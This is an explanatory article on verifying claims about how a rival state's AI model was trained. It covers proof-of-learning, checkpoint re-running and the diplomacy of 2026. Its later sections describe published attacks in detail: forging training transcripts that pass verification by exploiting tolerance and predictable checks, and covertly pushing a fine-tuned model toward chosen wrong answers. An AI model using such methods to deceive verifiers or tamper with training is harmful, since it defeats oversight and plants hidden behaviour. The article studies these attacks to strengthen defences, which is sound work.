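# Verifying how a rival's AI model was trained

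## What a claim about training says, and why a rival cannot take it on trust

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it made a model when the checker has reason to doubt them. The developer, which may be a company or a state, may claim that it used less than a certain amount of computing power, excluded certain data, or trained the model towards a certain goal. The finished model is a large file of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from the file how the model was trained. Researchers in machine learning, cryptography and arms control have therefore looked for evidence about the training that a developer could hand over, and for ways to test whether that evidence is genuine.

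Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement on AI can depend on whether each state can tell that the others are complying. A state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on only weakens itself, so a state that cannot check its rival's compliance may prefer not to sign.

### How developers train a model

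A large language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, the function returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights start out random, so the predictions are worthless at first. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the predictions are good.

Each small change goes as follows. The training program takes a batch of data, perhaps some thousands of passages of text, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. It then computes the loss, a single number for how badly the model did. The usual loss for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next: 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. The program averages this over the batch and works out the gradient, which tells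 it for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Then it moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights after *t* steps, Bₜ is the batch, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This update is called a gradient step. Developers use refinements that also keep running averages of earlier gradients, but the principle is the same. A large run may repeat the step hundreds of thousands of times.

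Some parts of training are random, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A computer draws these from a pseudo-random number generator, which gives the same draws whenever it starts from the same number, called the random seed. Someone with the seed, the ordered data, the code and the settings could in principle repeat the run and get the same weights. In practice, two executions of the same step can differ slightly, which complicates several of the proposed checks. Developers also save copies of the weights at particular moments, called checkpoints, mostly so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A checker can use a checkpoint to repeat one stretch of the run without starting from the beginning. The ordered data, code, settings, seeds and checkpoints together make up the training transcript.

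All this describes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Post-training follows, and does much to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. One part is fine-tuning, which takes more gradient steps on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a reward signal scores them, and the program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward may come from human raters, a second model that predicts human ratings, or an automatic test, such as checking whether code runs. The model generates much of the data for reinforcement learning during the run, so a transcript that listed only the files the developer started with would leave out most of this stage.

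### What a rival might want to check

Four claims come up most often.

- Total compute. The developer says that training used no more than a certain number of FLOP, a FLOP being one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on a chip. This can be false even if every step in the transcript is real. The run may have started from weights that an earlier, unmentioned run had already trained.
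- Data included or excluded. To support a claim that a particular document went in, the developer can point to the batch that held it. A claim that no document of some kind went in, say none on the engineering of viruses, covers every batch of every stage, and a transcript with one gap cannot support it.
- Objectives and reward signals. Two runs with the same tasks and different rewards can yield models that behave quite differently. When the reward comes from a program or from another model, an honest description has to cover that program or model too.
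- No other large run. This says nothing about the declared model. It concerns everything else the developer's chips were doing.

The British and American firms now building equipment for such checks work with similar lists of claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples: that certain chips are doing only inference (running a finished model) and no training, that the model in service is the one that passed agreed tests, and that training is following agreed code and data. The paper comes from Amodo, a hardware company with a commercial stake in the answer. Nobody has settled which claims the equipment should prove, and Amodo says it needs governments and companies to tell it which matter most, because some tools serve several claims and others serve only one.

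A rival usually asks about training because it wants to know how the model will act. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way, including in situations nobody has tested. For example, a model may be disposed to help with a cyberattack, or to refuse, before anyone has asked. The compute, data and rewards used in training are facts about the past. How far they determine a model's dispositions is a separate and harder question, and a verifier could confirm all four claims above without answering it.

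### Declared runs and undeclared ones

The fourth claim needs different evidence from the other three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, bases its whole scheme on this division. For declared uses of computing power, meaning those the developer has itself reported, the verifier must establish that the models and their outputs came about as described, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier must account for all the work done in the data centres it knows of, then rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

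Suppose a state declares one training run and hands over a completely accurate transcript of it. Over the following months, it uses the same chips to train a second, more dangerous model. The transcript contains no trace of the second run, so evidence of that run has to come from the chips, the buildings, the power supply, or people who work there.

A complete inventory of a state's chips shows how much training it could have done, but not what it trained on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and wants states to be able to halt it. Its *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart starts from the hardware because most chips that run models can also train them, so a claim to use chips only for inference needs its own check. MIRI warns that monitoring only the largest data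 centres would push a cheater to spread its training over many smaller ones.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of AI chips working for several months. This keeps ordinary research out of the inspectors' sight. It also leaves out anything a developer can do with fewer chips, and it will leave out more if training becomes more efficient.

### The prover, the verifier and the secret between them

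Cryptographers describe problems of this kind with two roles. The prover trained the model and makes claims about the training, and the verifier checks those claims. A good protocol lets an honest prover pass and makes a dishonest one fail. Both requirements matter here, since even occasionally accusing an honest state of cheating could wreck the agreement the protocol was meant to protect.

How strict the check must be depends on what sort of cheating the verifier expects. Many proposals assume a covert adversary, a prover who will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. The chance of detection needed to deter such a prover depends on the stakes. Let G be what the prover gains by cheating undetected, C what it loses if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught. The prover benefits on average from cheating only when (1 − *p*)G > *p*C, or *p* < G/(G + C). If the loss is nine times the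 gain, a detection rate of just over one in ten is enough to deter cheating, so the verifier can check only a sample. If the gain is nine times the loss, the verifier needs to catch more than nine cheats in ten. A state that expected a decisive military lead from a secret model might well see its position that way. The assumption of a covert adversary is sensible for a company that fears for its reputation and its licence, but much more doubtful for a government in an arms race.

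MIRI argues that some of these tools would be overkill for domestic law, because companies tend to be less adversarial towards their own government and less willing to break its rules. A rival state can write its own rules, forge documents and pressure witnesses, but it cannot so easily refuse to take part without others drawing conclusions. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of violation in nuclear non-proliferation, and suggest that an AI agreement could treat it the same way.

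The simplest check would be for the prover to hand over the full training transcript and for the verifier to repeat the run, but this would be expensive and no rival would agree to it. The transcript contains the weights, and whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. It also contains the training data and code, which developers guard as trade secrets and governments increasingly treat as matters of national security. Fuller disclosure makes checking easier but also lets the verifier steal more. Amodo proposes agreeing on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while keeping the weights, the training and customer data, the evaluation sets and unrelated infrastructure details hidden. This leaves open whose machines would do the checking, since neither side will trust the other's hardware.

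Opinions differ on how near a solution is. Harack and colleagues think that verified rules for AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, and they say this estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions. Their example needs special hardware in the data centres and another data centre, verified by both sides, for confidential computations. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until research has progressed substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner. The two assessments are compatible, but "within a few years" is too hopeful a summary on its own. Amodo's pilot for re-running computations consists of one rack of Nvidia chips, while the runs that worry governments occupy thousands.

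### What present rules ask for

Existing law does not attempt any of this. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would reach that total in about 29 days. The developer does the counting, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The count should include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training, so a developer could understate it by leaving out a stage, without forging any number. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and it can impose fines. These are real powers over a company that does business in Europe, but they would be of little use against a foreign government's laboratory.

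In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above the threshold had to report to the federal government on their training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. This order, too, relied on the companies' own figures. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both thresholds use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, which MIRI calls useful but imperfect.

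### The diplomacy of 2026

In a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo says verification technology would let the United States and China both pace development without naively trusting each other.

The two governments discussed AI at their summit in Washington two months later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both, which announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington promised the next exchange by November and called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing used "AI". The quoted text doesn't mention verification. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident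 channel* expected a system for notifying each other of incidents and no comprehensive governance of AI.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to bdnews24.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When asked what his preferred minimal safeguards would be, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails", but no details were available on what they would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

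The most definite result was an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent described it on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these reports mentions any step towards checking how the other side trains its models. Guardrails on training would need such checks, but an incident channel does not, since a government can warn another about a runaway system without revealing how it came to be. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's report on the incident channel, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship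 could support, though he said talking could help build confidence.

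## How a training transcript is checked by re-running parts of it

A verifier who can't repeat a whole training run can still repeat parts of it, starting from a checkpoint. Each gradient step depends only on the preceding weights, the batch and the settings, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the run reached that checkpoint. If the result matches the next checkpoint in the transcript, that stretch of training probably happened as the prover described.

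*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed checking a chosen number of these stretches. Checking more of them gives more assurance but takes more computation. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea into a full protocol, which most later work takes as its starting point.

### What the prover logs and what the verifier repeats

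At each training step, the prover's program records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. A hash is a short string computed from a file. In practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash, so a developer who publishes a hash fixes the file's content without revealing it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The program also saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. After training, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a time stamp. If the training data is private, the prover can withhold it until the verifier asks for particular batches. The hashes prevent the prover from substituting other data at that point.

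The verifier works as follows:

1. It checks the starting weights. Training programs draw these from a few well-known random distributions, and a statistical test shows whether each layer of the network fits the distribution the prover named. If the prover started from an existing model, it must supply a transcript for that model too, and so on back to a random start.
2. It picks a segment, meaning two logged checkpoints θₜ and θₜ₊ₖ with *k* steps between them. It obtains the batches for those steps and compares them with the hashes.
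3. Starting from θ′ₜ = θₜ, it repeats the *k* steps with the ordinary update rule, θ′ᵢ₊₁ = θ′ᵢ − η ∇L(θ′ᵢ; Bᵢ).
4. It accepts the segment if d(θ′ₜ₊ₖ, θₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ. Here d is a distance between two sets of weights, such as the ordinary straight-line distance, and δ is the tolerance. A single failed segment is enough to reject the transcript.

The test on the starting weights is quite sensitive. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, one image classifier failed it after about seven training steps, when its accuracy was barely above guessing, and another failed after a single step. A prover would therefore struggle to present weights from an undisclosed earlier run as a fresh start, which matters for any claim about total compute.

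### How much disagreement to allow

The verifier needs a tolerance because two executions of the same step differ slightly, and these differences build up as each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Jia and colleagues add a random term to the update rule to model these differences. They prove that the entropy of the run, roughly the logarithm of the number of paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. An honest verifier who repeats an honest run from start to finish should therefore expect to get different final weights.

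They measured the effect on two standard image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of 50,000 small training images in 10 and 100 classes. Each model trained for 200 epochs, or passes through its data, and each epoch took 390 steps, for a total of 78,000. They compared the effect with d_ref, the distance between two models that have the same architecture and data but separate random starts and batch orders, and whose weights are therefore effectively unrelated.

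When the verifier repeated one step of the ResNet-20 run, the error was about 0.1% of d_ref, but it rose to about 95% when the verifier repeated all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and batches. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the error for the full run to 57%, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not reduce the error for ResNet-50.

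So the tolerance δ must be above the largest error in an honest prover's segments and below d_ref, and *k* must be small enough to leave a gap between the two. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) uses a stricter definition, which puts δ far below d_ref. Any slack in the tolerance gives a dishonest prover room to cheat, and published attacks have exploited it.

Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, kept the error well below d_ref, and concluded that a prover need not store anything extra. But with fewer checkpoints, the verifier has to do more computation. Their protocol re-runs Q segments in every epoch, so with S steps per epoch and *k* steps between checkpoints, the verifier repeats a share Q*k*/S of the whole run. If the prover saves one checkpoint per epoch, then *k* = S, and even one check per epoch means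 repeating all of the training. With a checkpoint every 12 steps, one check per epoch repeats only 3% of the run, but the prover has to store more than 30 times as many checkpoints. The number of checkpoints per epoch multiplied by the share of the run repeated always equals Q, so for a fixed Q, reducing one increases the other.

Re-running steps also exposes training data to the verifier. According to Jia and colleagues' formula, re-running 3% of each epoch for 200 epochs would expose 99.8% of the pictures at least once, because each epoch uses the same pictures in a new order. For a language model trained on most of its text only once, re-running 3% of the steps would expose only about 3% of the text.

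### Running training backwards

Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind for the transcript. If someone stole a model and claimed to have trained it, the true owner could produce the transcript to dispute the claim. If a company spread a training run over computers it did not control, it could use the transcript to check that their operators had done the work correctly.

The thief in the ownership case has the final weights, the architecture and the data but no transcript, and must invent a path that ends at the stolen weights. One way would be to run training backwards, which means finding the earlier weights θₜ₋₁ that satisfy

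θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁; B) = θₜ

The unknown weights also appear inside the gradient, so for a deep network there is no known formula for them. A program has to guess the weights, compute the gradient, check the error and guess again. Each guess takes at least one gradient computation, which is most of the work of an ordinary training step. Jia and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and needed at least about ten times as many gradient computations as training. Taking fewer, bigger backward steps soon made the errors too large. When they reversed 50 steps of the ResNet runs, the weights they reached also failed the test for a random start.

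From this they claim that reversing a training run takes at least as much computation as training. Their abstract presents this as a result of their analysis and experiments, but the body of the paper states it as a conjecture that covers only methods that solve the equation numerically. Attackers have since used other methods to build passing transcripts with less computation than honest training takes.

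Unlike the thief, a government that wants to mislead a rival did train the model and has a genuine transcript, but it may want to hide one dataset or one stage. It may also be willing to pay for extra computation, so a guarantee that forgery takes as much computation as training is much less useful against a state than against a thief. Segment checking is still useful between states, because a verifier who repeated every run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers it supervised. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) makes this point and includes proof-of-learning in a scheme for checking compliance with rules on large training runs.

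### Choosing which segments to check

In Jia and colleagues' method, the verifier sorts each epoch's segments by how far the weights moved and re-runs the Q segments with the largest movement, instead of choosing segments at random. It checks these because a forged transcript is likely to contain a large change in the weights somewhere, while honest training mostly makes small ones.

The test case was a spliced transcript. The cheater briefly trains a new model from a random start, switches to the stolen weights, and then trains those a little further. Every update in the transcript is genuine except the switch. The switch was about as large as d_ref and far larger than any genuine update, so re-running only the largest update in each epoch was enough to find it. A verifier that spent the same effort on random steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

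A prover that knows this rule and the value of Q can fill each epoch with enough large but genuine updates to use up the verifier's checks. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a larger Q, some additional random checks, or tests of the model's performance during training, since very large updates would probably damage it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, that a cheat can design a transcript to get past any fixed rule for what looks suspicious.

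Random checks avoid this problem, because the chance of detection then depends only on how much of the run is fake. Suppose the prover faked a share *f* of the segments, every faked segment fails when the verifier re-runs it, and the prover could not predict which ones the verifier would pick. Each check misses the fakes with probability 1 − *f*, so *q* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^q, and

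chance of catching a fake = 1 − (1 − *f*)^q

| Share of segments faked | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

The formula does not include the length of the run, so the same 300 checks repeat 3% of the work in a run with 10,000 segments but only 0.03% in a run with a million. Random checking is therefore attractive for very large runs, as long as the cheating is spread over a reasonable part of them.

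The number of checks the verifier needs depends on what the prover would gain by cheating and lose if caught. If 1% of the segments are faked, 11 checks are enough to deter a covert adversary whose loss would be nine times its gain, but 230 are needed if the gain would be nine times the loss.

A small fake is much harder to find. If the prover faked one segment in 10,000, the verifier would have to repeat 9,500 segments, nearly the whole run, to have a 95% chance of checking the faked one. Yet one segment may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret signal. Checking the largest updates would help only if the tampering moved the weights unusually far. A sensible verifier would check both random segments and the largest updates, but a small, careful change could still escape detection.

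More checks also mean more false alarms, because an honest prover has to pass every one. If an honest segment exceeds the tolerance one time in a thousand, 300 independent checks would reject 26% of honest transcripts, which would be intolerable between rival states. A verifier could repeat any failed check before accusing anyone, or loosen the tolerance, but a looser tolerance lets more tampering through.

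### Random checks put to the test

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still listed proof-of-learning among unsolved verification problems. Later work has mostly changed how the verifier chooses its sample or who does the re-running.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the sampling formula directly, using a protocol for scientists who check each other's published results. One scientist trains a model and commits to its checkpoints after each epoch, and a second re-runs 10 randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. To simulate cheating, the researchers stopped some runs early and filled in the rest of the record. With a tenth of the run faked, under the formula, at most 35% of the faked runs should pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the network. With three tenths faked, the limit is 3% and the measured rates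 were 2% to 4%, and with half faked, none passed.

On the worst of the three networks, 22 of the 45 fakes passed, and the researchers traced why. In 21 of them, by chance, none of the ten draws landed on a faked segment. In the last case, the verifier drew a segment in which only the first 35 of 50 steps were genuine, but accepted it because its error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error relative to how far the weights should have moved during the segment, so an error of 1 means that the logged weights had not moved at all.

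On that network, an image classifier, hardware noise raised the tolerance to as much as 0.84 in some trials. At that tolerance, the check would accept a logged checkpoint that had covered less than a fifth of the distance it should have. The formula assumes that every faked segment fails the check, which is false when the tolerance is this loose.

The same experiments show why re-running is worth the effort. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fakes from statistics the prover reported about its gradients, such as their size and spread. None of their detectors did much better than chance, because the cheating prover had copied the statistics from genuine training.

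The protocol also reduces storage, because the scientist can delete an epoch's checkpoints once the verifier has drawn its segments from that epoch. Peak storage fell by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier draws a fixed total number of segments during the run, the scientist knows after the last draw that nobody will check the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of being checked. They also point out that their protocol, as described, does not ensure that each segment starts where the previous one ended. A scientist could show segments from one run and submit the model from another, unless the verifier also compares the hash at the end of each segment with the one at the start of the next.

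The three networks in the experiments had at most 500,000 weights, and nobody designed a transcript specifically to pass the re-running check. Checking one submission took under 1.5 seconds, but the verifier first trained a complete reference model, partly to set the tolerance. With that training included, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the run, which nobody could manage for a frontier model.

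### Training on other people's computers

Other variants come from decentralised training, in which strangers rent out computers or earn cryptocurrency for training models. Zhao and colleagues want training to replace the deliberately useless calculations that secure currencies such as Bitcoin. The prover must use random seeds that the protocol assigns, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen stages, allowing almost no discrepancy. They aim only to make cheating unprofitable, not to catch every cheat, so the verifier can do much less work. The share of the run it repeats shrinks roughly as (log E)/E as the number of epochs E grows, or as 1/E if the prover puts down a deposit about as large as its reward.

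This works because a cheat in such a market mainly saves the cost of the computation it skipped, and a fine can exceed that saving. The guarantee does not extend to a state that hides a dangerous capability, because the state gains something other than money saved on computation.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the decentralised training company Gensyn, compares results from different providers instead of using sampling. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if their final weights match. If the weights differ, a referee asks each provider for hashes of its checkpoints and finds the first interval in which the hashes differ. The providers repeat that interval with more frequent checkpoints until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one training step. The referee then uses the same method to find the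 first disputed operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. It needs to compute only that operation to see who is wrong, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

If each provider keeps 20 checkpoints per round, settling a dispute requires repeating less than 6% of the training job. For a model with 8 billion weights, 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, the share to repeat falls to about 1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes.

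The scheme always finds the correct result if at least one provider is honest. Faking even one segment in 10,000 would gain nothing, because a single wrong operation changes the final hash. But honest providers must get numbers that are identical to the last bit. Arun and colleagues wrote software for this, which so far works only when each provider uses a single chip. They dismiss proof-of-learning as perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks, though Gensyn has an obvious interest in this scheme. To use it, rival states would need another party that both trusted to repeat the whole run. That party would need the prover's code and data, and as much computing power as the prover had used.

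## Published attacks on proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues claimed that a spoof, a false transcript built to pass verification, would require at least as much computation as honest training. Within the year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) contradicted this claim in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, which reported spoofs that passed verification with less computation than honest training. The protocol's seven inventors then studied its weaknesses with Congyu Fang. Their paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, criticizes the earlier attacks and presents new ones that require much less computation.

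### Altered training data

Jia and colleagues tested forgers who looked for a training path that fits the data, but their rules also allowed a forger to modify the data. Zhang and colleagues did so, modifying the data to fit an invented path. Changes to a picture that no human would notice can alter the gradient it produces, much as they can make a classifier mislabel it.

Their simplest version, which they called a strawman, tried to cross one large gap in the weights with a single altered batch. After about as much time as honest training takes, its error on CIFAR-10 was still eight times that of an honest transcript. Fang and colleagues could not make it work either. They suggest that a picture of 3,072 numbers offers too little control over an update to 270,000 weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since a batch of 128 pictures contains about 393,000 numbers.

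The versions that worked divide the path into many small gaps, so the altered pictures only have to produce a gradient close to zero. Zhang and colleagues put the computation needed for each forged step at 31 gradient computations. Honest training took 78,000, so a forged transcript would take less computation if it had fewer than about 2,500 steps. In timed tests, forgeries passed and saved time if they had between 1,000 and 4,000 steps on CIFAR-10, but only between 1,300 and 1,700 on CIFAR-100. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the fastest of these forgeries took about a quarter of the honest training time on CIFAR-10 and about three quarters on CIFAR-100. A variant that altered many batches together reduced these shares to about a sixth and three eighths.

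Fang and colleagues object that the attack worked only because its designers chose lax settings. On CIFAR-100, the designers used 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 0.1, a tenth of the distance between two unrelated models. The verifier should set both numbers, and when Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the attack failed. Training software adds small constants to keep its arithmetic stable, so the gradient never quite reaches zero, and a tight tolerance exposes the remaining gradient. The fix is therefore a tighter tolerance and a shorter interval, which requires storing more checkpoints. The criticism is a little unfair, though, because Jia and colleagues had recommended one checkpoint per epoch, an interval of 390 steps.

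The two groups also disagree about how much work a forgery takes. Fang and colleagues timed the released code, and by their count each forged step takes as much work as about 144 honest ones. At that rate, even a 1,000-step forgery would take more work than honest training. Zhang and colleagues' timings contradict this, and neither paper resolves the difference.

### The room that hardware noise leaves

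Fang and colleagues found a way to exploit the tolerance δ that takes less computation. If the weights move far less than δ both in the log and when the verifier repeats the segment, the two results must differ by less than δ, whatever the data. A transcript in which the weights barely change between checkpoints will therefore pass even if no training took place. The small movements can still add up to a large one. With δ at 0.8% of the distance between unrelated models, 125 unexplained movements of size δ in the same direction would cover the whole distance.

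In tests on Jia and colleagues' two image classifiers, with a tolerance of 0.008, the verifier repeated every segment and still accepted the forgeries. Inventing a segment took no more compute than running the model once on a batch, while each step of honest training takes about three times that. With 100 steps between checkpoints, the forgery took about a three-hundredth of the compute of honest training. Random sampling does not help against this attack, because it relies on false segments failing when the verifier repeats them.

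A verifier could lower δ, but would start to reject honest transcripts. Fang and colleagues instead suggest a tolerance that depends on how far the weights moved. In the version they tested, the difference between the logged and repeated movements had to be smaller than either one, so the two movements must point within 60 degrees of each other and the longer must be less than twice the shorter. This rule caught both their own attack and the one by Zhang and colleagues, and it accepted five honest runs with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual.

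The rule still allows large deviations, much like the loosest tolerances in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Fang and colleagues prove that a smallest tolerance exists for any required rate of accepting honest steps, but nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the prover's chips and software. If that smallest tolerance already lets in too many false updates, no setting will both accept enough honest steps and reject enough false ones.

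### Checks the prover can foresee

The original verifier repeats only the largest updates in each epoch, on the assumption that a false transcript will contain a suspiciously large one. Fang and colleagues showed that a forger who knows this rule can choose which updates the verifier checks. They let the verifier check five updates per epoch and built transcripts with five large, genuine updates in every epoch. The verifier picked those five every time and never examined the false ones. Because the updates it checked were genuine, a tighter tolerance would not have helped.

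The forger has to genuinely train only the segments that the verifier will check. With a checkpoint every ten steps, five segments make up about 13% of a 390-step epoch, and forging the rest takes very little compute. Fang and colleagues' formula gives less than 5%, but it divides the number of genuine segments by the number of steps, which understates the compute needed when a segment has more than one step.

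Checking more of the largest updates makes forgery more work but doesn't prevent it. If the verifier instead picks updates at random after the prover has committed to the transcript, the forger can't control which ones are checked. Ideally, the verifier would check a small set of updates whose correctness guaranteed that of all the others. Fang and colleagues call this a representative subset and say that nobody knows how to find one.

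### Why nobody can prove the protocol secure

These forgeries contain updates that training could not have produced. A forger might instead look for a sequence of genuine training updates that reaches the stolen weights with less compute than the original training used. Better checking could not expose such a transcript, because every step in it would be correct.

Fang and colleagues call a forging method *c*-cheap if, given the data and the final weights, it produces a valid transcript using less than *c*E computation on average. Here E is the average computation used in honest training, and *c* is less than 1. Proving the protocol secure would require proving that no such method exists.

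For some simple models, the loss has a single lowest point, and everyone who trains for long enough arrives at the same weights. The loss of a deep network has many low points and many routes to them. Nobody knows whether a given final model implies a unique training path, or whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to find a path that takes less compute. Fang and colleagues conclude that proving proof-of-learning robust requires a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

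Their experiments give some reassurance. They trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, changing only the random start and the order of the data, and the final weight vectors were about 71 units apart, although their length was only 55. An honest second run will therefore not reproduce the stolen model by chance. They also checked every training picture and found none for which an update would bring a forger's model closer to the stolen one, either at the start or after 200 epochs, so reordering the data looks hopeless. Synthetic data and a specially designed update rule also failed to reach the stolen model.

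Fang and colleagues believe that no method of this kind that takes little compute currently exists, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence about methods nobody has invented yet. The successful attacks all exploited the tolerance or the choice of checks, and both have partial fixes.

### Attacks and defences since 2024

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, wrote that nobody had yet fixed the weakness in schemes based on re-running training. They also broke a newer scheme that checks only statistics of the logged training path. In the scheme they propose, the verifier constructs artificial data that would reproduce parts of the path, then tests whether models trained on that data perform well. If the path was forged, they should perform poorly. The scheme picks the best of several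 rival claims to a model, whereas an arms-control verifier has only one transcript and must accept or reject it.

Zhao and colleagues say that their assigned random seeds and random checks catch both groups' attacks, because the verifier no longer needs a loose tolerance. They concede in a footnote that different machines round numbers differently, and they rely on high precision and a very low tolerance to handle this. The defence therefore works only if the verifier's chips can repeat the training almost exactly.

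*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack most relevant to states, in which the attacker is a cloud provider paid to fine-tune a customer's model. The provider carries out the declared training but adds a push towards a chosen wrong answer, as strong as the distance check allows. It spends more than an honest provider would. For each model, the researchers targeted the 100 examples on which its correct answer was least secure. They tested their own version of the distance check, with a tolerance measured from honest runs. The table gives the share of targeted answers that the attack changed while passing the check.

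| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Using a short interval, the fix for Zhang and colleagues' attack, protected the language model but not the image classifier. Performance tests would not have revealed the tampering. In a separate trial without checks on the updates, the attacker changed all ten answers it targeted in both Qwen3-4B and ResNet-152, and accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

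Su and colleagues propose comparing gradients instead of weights. After repeating a segment, the verifier computes one gradient at its own weights and another at the logged weights, using the same batch, and compares them number by number. The differences at every percentile, from the smallest to the largest, must stay within limits set by honest runs on several kinds of chip. This comparison is more likely to expose a large change to a few weights, which a single overall distance can hide. No attack succeeded against it, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, and it rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments.

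Those results cover fine-tuning of small models. In the tests on Qwen3-4B, the provider trained only about 25 million of the model's roughly four billion weights. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's running averages. Their protocol does not keep the training data private, and it relies on a financial deposit to deter cheating because the verifiers repeat only a sample of the segments.

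Other recent proposals change what the verifier has to trust. *PoLO* (2025) replaces re-running with a chain of watermarks embedded during training. This could help settle who owns a model, but a rival state does not usually dispute ownership. *Training Witnesses* (2026) allows for a malicious trainer who controls the code, data and memory, and bases its security on the correctness of hashing steps that take little compute. Its verifier needs the complete starting state of the run. This reveals little if the run starts from random weights, but verifying a fine-tuning run would mean handing over the model being fine-tuned.

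### When the prover is a state

All these attacks and defences concern thieves, contractors or cloud providers. Chang and colleagues exclude attackers with unlimited resources, on the grounds that they would do better to train honestly. That reasoning does not cover a state that has already trained its model and will spend extra resources to hide part of the run.

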